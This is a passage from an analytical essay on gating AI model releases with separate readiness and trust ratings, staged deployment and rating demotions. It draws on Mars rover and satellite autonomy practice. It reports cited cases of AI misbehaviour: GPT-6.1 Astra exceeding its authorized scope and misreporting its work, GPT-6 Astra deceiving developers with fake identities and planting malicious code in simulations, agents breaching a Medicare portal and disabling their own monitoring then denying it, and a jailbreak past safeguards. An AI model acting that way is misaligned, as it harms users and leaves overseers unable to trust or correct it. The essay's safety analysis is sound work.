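Anthropic's August report shows this dependence unusually clearly because it breaks the argument about misalignment into numbered claims. Misalignment here means that a model pursues goals or behaves in ways its developers did not intend. The first claim, about ability, is that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", which roughly means the ability to do harm unnoticed. Anthropic then argues that the misalignment it knows about would do little harm, and that severe, pervasive misalignment it doesn't know about is very unlikely. Further claims concern whether safeguards would prevent a catastrophe. For the hardest case, pervasive and undetected misalignment, Anthropic says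 only that catastrophic harm is "somewhat likely to be mitigated."

Some invented numbers show how much can hang on the claim about ability. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a model is severely misaligned, a 5% chance that it could act on this without being noticed, and a 50% chance that the remaining safeguards would fail. If these are independent, the chance of disaster is

0.02 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.0005

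or one in 2,000. If a later model certainly has the ability, the middle factor becomes 1 and the result is one in 100, which is 20 times as high, even though nothing about the model's goals or the safeguards has changed.

Even that is probably too optimistic, because the factors aren't independent. A model that is good at acting unnoticed may also be good at hiding misalignment during tests and evading monitoring. If the chance of undetected misalignment rose to 5% and the chance that the safeguards fail rose to 80%, the combined chance would be 4%.

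Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. Limited capability is the part of the argument that will weaken most as models improve. They also called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

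This review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could also veto the review's publication or remove any part of it. Jurkovic and colleagues state that the company removed nothing and that none of their conclusions changed while it checked their work. The published verdict is quite critical, so the veto probably did not soften it much, but the review would be easier to trust without a veto.

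METR's earlier reviews suggest that the problem has been growing. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) concerned Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, for which Anthropic put the risk of sabotage at "very low but not negligible". METR agreed, partly because of the limits of what Opus 4 could do. Reviewing the report on Opus 4.6 the following March, METR (2026) warned that the model's awareness of being tested might weaken the alignment assessment. In August Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low". As the models became more capable, the argument that their limits kept the risk low was getting weaker, and alignment testing, the main alternative, was getting harder to rely on. The reports don't form a neat trend, however, because they don't all cover the same threat.

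Readiness and trust can't be fully separated. More testing tends to raise both, because some of the same evidence counts toward each rating, but making a model more powerful can raise its readiness and lower trust in it.

A developer can still make a trust rating more useful by recording the reasons for it. An agent might deserve trust because it lacks the skill to do serious harm, because it has shown no inclination to, or because something outside it would stop the harm. When a more capable version arrives, reviewers can drop the first reason and check whether the others are enough to meet the required trust level. It seems the other reasons might not have been enough for the models METR reviewed.

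In the August report, Anthropic also argues that misaligned models are more likely to cause a catastrophe through use inside the company, where they may help build their successors, than through customers' use. A gate at public release would therefore come after the more dangerous step. The developer's own staff are users too, so giving them a new model calls for a separate decision with its own trust bar.

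### GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, reports that people expected the model to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at handling tasks without human help. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, reports that it did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, which tested whether it stayed within its authorized scope and whether it accurately reported what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave these results as the reason for the decision.

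This is the clearest public example of a system becoming more ready while trust in it fell. The two weaknesses are especially serious in a model whose main strength is working alone for hours. A person working alongside a model will often notice when it goes beyond its task, but when it works alone, its own report may be the only thing anyone reads. An average of its capability and alignment scores might well have favored release.

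Comparing a new model with the previous one is a sensible minimum, but it is a good standard only if the previous model was acceptable. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) cites a report by the UK's AI Security Institute, which found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. It created fake identities to deceive developers, used fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews and delivered malicious code to open-source projects. The model often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, which makes the result harder to interpret, but it also attacked targets that it had stated were real. GPT-6 Astra was already on sale when the report came out. If a developer only requires each model to be no worse than the last, customers can be stuck with the last one's faults.

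OpenAI said it would keep using the same base model for future versions of GPT-6 while it worked on the failings. That is a reasonable way to save an expensive piece of work, but it creates a statistical problem for the gate. Imagine that a model with a serious fault still has a 10% chance of passing the alignment tests by luck. If the developer tries ten versions that all have the fault, and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

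1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

Training a model against the tests can teach it to pass them without fixing the fault they are meant to detect. The developer should therefore keep some tests out of training and use them only for the final release decision.

Jackson thinks OpenAI was right to stop the release but that no private company should make such decisions alone. OpenAI shelved the model just before its annual developer event, and some users responded by promising to switch to Anthropic. A competitor under the same pressure might have released the model. Jackson wants governments to assess models and decide whether they are safe enough. The case for that is strong when the people who could be harmed aren't the developer's customers, though a regulator would need far better access than METR had for its October review. It would also need a rule for combining its findings. If it averaged the scores,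 it could approve the wrong models, and its approval would carry more authority than a company's.

### One model in three uses

The table below applies separate bars to an imaginary model with invented ratings. The trust ratings follow the stricter version of the scale, in which each level requires a record of how people and the system handled failures. The readiness bar is 7 for every use, because a release puts the model straight into its operational environment.

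The trust bar for each use depends on how severe the harm could be and how much control people have over what the model does. For coding with human review, the worst likely outcome is that an engineer misses a bad change and it takes a service down for a few hours. That might cost several hundred thousand dollars, but someone checks every change beforehand and can reverse it later. An unattended agent with email and payment accounts could pay a fraudulent invoice or send confidential files to a stranger. Nobody would check these actions first, and the losses could reach millions of dollars. A model that does cyber work for the public could help a criminal shut down a hospital.

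| Use (illustrative) | Readiness | Trust rating | Trust its severity demands | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding with human review | 8: the finished product passed its tests | TrRL 7: engineers at customer companies caught nearly all bad changes in live work | TrRL 5 | Release |
| Unattended agent with email and payment accounts | 7: a prototype worked in a few real accounts with small sums | TrRL 5: supervisors caught most planted faults in simulations | TrRL 8 | Do not release in this form |
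| Cyber work open to the public | 8: the finished tool passed tests on networks with active defenders | TrRL 4, for the safeguards: outside testers failed to get past them under several conditions | TrRL 8, and any known way around the safeguards blocks release | Withhold from the public |

If the developer averaged readiness and trust and required a score of at least 6, it would release the model for all three uses. Requiring the lower rating to be at least 6 would give the right decisions for now. But once the payment agent reached TrRL 6, its lower rating would be 6 and it would pass, even though its severity requires TrRL 8.

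The trust rating for cyber work has to refer to the safeguards, because the operators who usually judge trust may include criminals. Someone who uses the model to break into a hospital may find its performance entirely acceptable and understandable.

All three decisions would stay the same if any one rating or bar were wrong by one level, which matters because assessors can easily disagree by that much. A use that passed or failed by a single level would need a second panel or more tests before anyone relied on the decision.

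The bar is so high for the payment agent because it makes so many payments. If 1,000 companies each let it make 200 payments a day, it makes 200,000 a day in total. Even after 3,000 representative tests without a mistake, the upper limit on its error rate is 0.1%, which would allow 200 wrong payments a day, or $2 million a day at $10,000 per payment.

The developer could spend a year collecting evidence for TrRL 8, or it could change the use. If the agent only prepared payments of up to $500, and a person approved them each morning, the same 200 errors would put at most $100,000 a day at risk, and the person would catch some of them. The severity might then require no more than TrRL 5, which the agent already has. But the agent got that rating while working alone, with supervisors watching for faults, and approving a list of 200 payments is a different job. The developer would have to plant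 some false invoices in the list and count how many the approver catches.

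## Releasing in stages and lowering a rating afterwards

An agent that pays bills can't get past Trust Readiness Level (TrRL) 6 without working on real bills, because TrRL 7 requires operators to judge it in its operational environment. But a company would be reckless to hand its accounts to an agent with a low trust rating. Space operators get around this problem by giving a new system very little authority in its real environment at first, then adding more as its record grows.

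### AEGIS on three Mars rovers

Without the AEGIS targeting software, a Mars rover that has finished a drive sends pictures to Earth and waits until at least the next day for scientists to pick a rock to examine.

In *AEGIS Automated Targeting for the MER Opportunity Rover*, Estlin, Bornstein and colleagues describe how they prepared the software for its first rover. They checked individual functions with 348 small tests and ran the whole program on 246 pictures of different kinds of Martian terrain. They then tried it on a full copy of the rover in an indoor sandbox, where they interrupted the software, cut its memory and gave it bad settings. To pass, the software had to either work or fail without harming the rover.

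The team uploaded AEGIS in December 2009, when Opportunity had been on Mars for almost six years. According to Hobbs and colleagues, teams are more willing to accept the risk of autonomy after a mission has met its main goals, so they sometimes test it then. At first, AEGIS only planned observations. In March 2010, the team ran all its parts together for the first time, and AEGIS found a large, dark rock near a crater and photographed it without human approval.

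AEGIS still had narrow authority. Scientists specified what kind of rock to look for, and operators set a time limit after which it would stop. The rover also had to load the software before each use, and the next routine shutdown cleared it from memory, so AEGIS ran only when someone had scheduled it.

Estlin and colleagues list the results of 16 runs. In ten, all or nearly all the targets AEGIS picked were rocks. In three it found nothing, once because it ran out of time. In the other three, most or all of its targets were wrong, including the rover's own tracks and something near the horizon.

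All three bad runs involved pictures that showed mainly soil. There were only five such pictures, so AEGIS was wrong more often than not on that kind of terrain and reliable almost everywhere else. An overall success rate would not have shown this. Operators wasted only a few photographs learning it, and they can ignore AEGIS's choices on sandy ground. An AI developer should likewise use the early stages of a release to find out when a model fails as well as how often.

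AEGIS next went to Curiosity, where it aims a laser at spots no more than half a millimeter wide. Francis, Estlin and colleagues report in *AEGIS Intelligent Targeting Deployed for the Curiosity Rover's ChemCam Instrument* that engineers installed it in October 2015 and completed a new series of checks before routine use began in May 2016. In keeping with the heritage rule, AEGIS had to go through these checks despite its years of use on Opportunity.

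*AEGIS autonomous targeting for ChemCam on Mars Science Laboratory* (2017) found that over 2.5 kilometers of new terrain, the software chose the most desired material more than 93% of the time, compared with an expected rate of about 24% without intelligent targeting. The alternative to AEGIS was often to fire the laser at whatever lay in a fixed spot beside the rover. NASA JPL's *Laser Targeting AI Yields More Mars Science* adds that AEGIS worked at times when the rover would otherwise have been waiting for a command.

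After these two successes, NASA included AEGIS in the main mission of its next rover, Perseverance, instead of waiting for an extended one.

### Satellites that only behave as if they are close

Choosing the wrong rock does a rover little harm, but an error in a satellite's approach to another can destroy both. In 2005 the DART mission, which was meant to show that a spacecraft could meet a satellite without help, accidentally hit its target after a series of faults.

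Hobbs and colleagues describe a safer sequence of tests, borrowed from work on drones. Engineers first simulate both satellites on a computer and then put one on a physical test bed on the ground. Next, a real satellite in orbit maneuvers around a simulated one. After that, two real satellites fly at a safe distance while their software treats them as much closer. They might practice an approach at 1 kilometer while they are actually 50 kilometers apart, so an error that would have caused a collision does no damage. The satellites approach each other for real only after these tests.

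A developer could test an email agent in much the same way. The agent would read a real inbox and write real replies, but the mail server would hold them for a person to read. In the next stage, the server would deliver replies only to volunteers who had agreed to receive some mistaken messages.

The comparison is imperfect because a language model might infer from unanswered emails that it is in a test, whereas a satellite's software accepts the positions that engineers feed it. The volunteer stage is worth the extra trouble because volunteers reply to the model's emails.

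### Limits that a machine can check

Run-time assurance lets operators give a system authority before they fully trust it, by using a separate mechanism to override the system before it crosses a safety limit. While Curiosity drives, its software checks the rover's condition eight times a second and stops the drive if its tilt or any other relevant condition is outside set limits.

This works because a sensor can measure tilt, the rover moves so slowly that it covers little ground between checks, and a parked rover is usually safe and can wait for instructions.

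A satellite keeps moving when its engines are off, so it needs a safe substitute for stopping. Hobbs and colleagues had to design one in the STARS project, the Air Force program that built a satellite controller and a filter for it. One rule required that a spacecraft that lost power would drift for an extended period without hitting the other spacecraft near it. They also worked on steering the spacecraft into elliptical parking orbits, where it can circle the other one safely without using fuel.

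Some limits on an AI agent are as easy to measure as tilt. An ordinary program can check how much money the agent is about to spend, how many files it wants to delete or whether an email address is outside the company. But no instrument measures whether an answer would help someone attack a hospital. Another AI model usually has to judge that, and it will sometimes mistake a harmful answer for a safe one or a safe answer for a harmful one.

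Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with a filter of this second kind. According to *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the filter sent queries on some sensitive topics to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. This resembles a spacecraft filter that switches to a backup controller, except that engineers have verified the spacecraft's backup. Anthropic set the filter cautiously, so it sometimes caught harmless requests. It triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average.

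The company later changed the biology safeguards, and the change "substantially reduces false positives," according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. That helps biologists who ask ordinary questions. But anyone whose trust in the model depends on the filter also needs to know whether it now blocks fewer dangerous requests.

Stopping an agent mid-job can also do damage. If a monitor cuts off an agent that has moved half of a company's customer records to a new database, both databases may be unusable. The developer can often build in a safe stop, such as by having the agent work on a copy that replaces the original only when the job is complete. If this isn't possible, the job needs a higher trust rating or a person in charge.

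A log of the filter's interventions would also be useful evidence. The STARS team designed a timeline to show operators when and why the filter had intervened. If a coding agent's filter normally intervenes in one job in 1,000 and the rate rises to one in 100, something about the agent or its work has probably changed, and the developer can investigate before anyone is harmed.

### Four stages for a model

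The table below adapts this approach to AI models. Each stage exposes more people to the model's mistakes, and each leaves something unknown that only a later stage or a different test can reveal.

| Stage | What happens | Who could be harmed | What the developer still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow use | The model gets real requests, but nobody acts on its output | Almost nobody, if the developer protects users' data | How people respond to its answers, and what its actions lead to |
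| Internal use | The developer's own staff use it for real work | The developer, and anyone whose systems the model can reach | How less expert users will manage |
| Vetted access | Approved organizations use it | Those organizations and their customers | What people who want to misuse it will try |
| General release | Anyone can use it | Anyone | How the next version will behave |

The size of each stage matters as much as the order. If a model completes *n* representative jobs without a failure, the rule of three still allows for about three failures in the next *n* jobs, or about 3*k* in a stage *k* times as large. A tenfold expansion could therefore bring about 30 failures, however long the clean record is. That may be acceptable if each failure is a bad answer that someone can correct. If a single failure could be disastrous, a clean record doesn't justify even a second stage of the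 same size, and the developer needs other evidence, such as that the model lacks a permission it would need to cause the failure.

### One model in two contexts

Anthropic introduced its most capable models roughly in this order. TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly, while keeping Mythos restricted* (2026) reports that about 150 organizations received an early version of Mythos starting in April 2026. In June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. The company gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers.

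Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the arrangement in place since November 9. The two products again share the same underlying model. Fable 5.2 has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone. Organizations working on cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2 through verification programs.

A single rating for the model would make no sense here, because the reasons to trust the two products are different. Evidence of the model's skill carries over between them wherever the safeguards don't interfere. But trust in Fable depends on whether the safeguards can withstand members of the public who try to get around them, while trust in Mythos depends more on whether Anthropic picks the right applicants and whether those it picks keep their access secure.

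Vetted users can discover a model's dangerous capabilities. If a security firm finds that Mythos can carry out a new kind of attack, Anthropic learns what Fable's safeguards have to block. But the firm's good conduct tells us almost nothing about how criminals will behave, so months without misuse by 150 carefully chosen organizations would be weak evidence that a public version is safe.

OpenAI used a different criterion, subscription price, to stage the release of its personal agents. The agents, called Dots, can browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts that the user connects. Fortune (2026) reports in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse…* that subscribers to more expensive plans had access from September, and that subscribers paying $20 a month got it on December 2.

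Starting with a smaller group limits the damage if something goes wrong, and the three months in between could have produced excellent evidence. Suppose 50,000 early subscribers each let their agent make 12 purchases. If none of the 600,000 purchases were wrong, the upper limit on the error rate would be one in 200,000, far lower than most developers could establish with simulated tests. But someone would have to check the purchases, because users may overlook a wrong subscription or a bad price.

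OpenAI does not appear to have published such a record, or a standard that Dots had to meet before the wider launch, though it may have used one internally. The only difference outsiders can see between the stages is the price, and paying more doesn't make someone better at supervising an agent. New subscribers would learn more from the rate of unwanted purchases and emails in the first three months, and from how often users caught them in time.

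### When a rating should fall

The machine-learning scale of Lavin and colleagues lets a technology return to an earlier level, whereas NASA's levels are often pictured as a ladder climbed once. They call these returns "switchbacks" and describe three kinds. In the first, engineers combining parts of a system discover a gap and send a part back for more research. In the second, a review panel sends something back, often because priorities or funding have changed. The third kind is built into the rules, so nobody has to argue for it. For instance, if engineers change any component of a deployed system, that component must return to level 7 or earlier and pass the later reviews again.

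The conditions a system operates in can change even if the system stays the same. Lavin and colleagues give the example of a project that uses cameras to detect meteors. Fireflies and other insects caused false detections at its stations in Australia and New Zealand. The researchers therefore want the owners of a deployed system to review it regularly, even if nothing seems wrong. An AI developer could do the same by giving every trust rating an expiry date.

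The built-in kind is the most useful for a commercial AI model, because a company under pressure to keep selling will find it hard to lower a rating voluntarily. The triggers below are proposed examples of the built-in kind.

| Trigger | What the developer does immediately | What restores the rating |
|---|---|---|
| A new version of the model | Runs it in shadow beside the old one | Good results on the same jobs, and new tests for dangerous capabilities |
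| A new tool or permission | Requires a person to approve each use of it | Tests of the whole system with the new access |
| A looser safeguard | Stops counting earlier tests of that safeguard | Outside testers fail to get past the new version |
| The agent exceeds its authority, even harmlessly | Removes the permission it misused | An explanation of the cause, and tests that would have caught it |
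| The agent interferes with its monitoring | Lowers every rating that relied on that monitor | A monitor the agent can't alter |

Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are an example of withdrawal and restoration. Soon after the June launch, a jailbreak, a technique for getting around the safeguards, prompted US export controls, and both models became unavailable. Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that they returned on July 1. Fable 5 had a new classifier that blocked the technique "in over 99% of cases."

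That figure is less reassuring than it looks. If 1% of attempts succeed and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts gets through is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Anthropic can make persistence harder by suspending accounts that keep trying. But the figure also covers only the technique that caused the trouble. Under the proposal above, Fable would regain its rating only after outside testers had looked for new techniques and found none that worked.

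### Trying the triggers on OpenAI's incidents

By October 16, 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents…* (2026). If every incident had lowered the rating of every OpenAI agent, the ratings would have fallen more than once a week in those two months, and customers would soon have ignored them. An incident should therefore lower the rating only for the permission and kind of work involved, unless its cause is likely to affect other uses.

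The 19 cases also don't show whether the failure rate was high or low, because nobody outside the company knows how many jobs the agents did. A competitor that published nothing would look better without being safer, and a rule that punished each disclosure would encourage companies to keep quiet. It would be fairer to make late disclosure a separate trigger for lowering the rating, with a larger penalty than for the incident itself.

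The most serious test of such a rule is a breach in Australia. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, the public health insurance system, in June, and that the government did not hear about it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable."

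A trigger based on exceeding authority would have fired, whereas one based on the amount of damage might not have. Exceeding authority is the better trigger because an agent that enters a system without permission and happens to do little harm could do a lot of harm the next time.

The three-month delay also shows that the proposal's rule needs two deadlines. The developer should have to detect an incident within a set time of its happening, and tell the people affected within a set time of discovering it. If OpenAI knew about the breach in June, it left the victim unable to protect itself. If it found out much later, its monitoring had missed an intrusion into a government system, and any rating that relied on that monitoring was too high.

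On October 20, OpenAI described two more cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the company thought the behavior might be "benign" over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation.

Under the last row of the table, every rating that depended on the monitoring would fall, whatever the agents' reasons. The neural network in the STARS design can't send a command that bypasses its filter, but an agent with broad access to a company's computers may be able to reach the monitor itself. The false denial also shows why an agent's statements about its own behavior can't restore its rating.

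OpenAI could not have met the conditions for restoration at that point, because it couldn't explain the cause. A developer in that position can still remove the agents' access to the monitoring system, which would prevent a repeat by the same route.

### Where stages and demotions stop working

AEGIS could not affect Opportunity until engineers uploaded it. A frontier model has no equally clear starting point, because its developer may let it use tools during training and put it to work on internal projects long before considering a release. The first gate should therefore come when it first gets access to anything outside an isolated test system, even if only a few researchers can use the model.

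Lowering a rating also has little effect unless the developer still controls the model. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw a permission from every customer within minutes. If it has published the weights, it can announce a lower rating, but existing copies will keep working. The rating at publication therefore has to hold for every later use, including by people who have retrained the model to remove its safeguards. Before deciding whether to publish the weights, the developer can offer the model through its own service and have testers try to remove the safeguards. It should publish the weights only if the model would be acceptable without those safeguards.

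Even complete control can't undo some harms. A developer can shut an agent down a second after it emails a patient's records to a stranger, but the stranger still has them. Shutting it down also can't take back instructions for making a weapon, or money that a thief has already withdrawn. Harms like these have to be prevented, either by a program that holds the message or payment until someone approves it, or by not giving the agent permission to send it at all.
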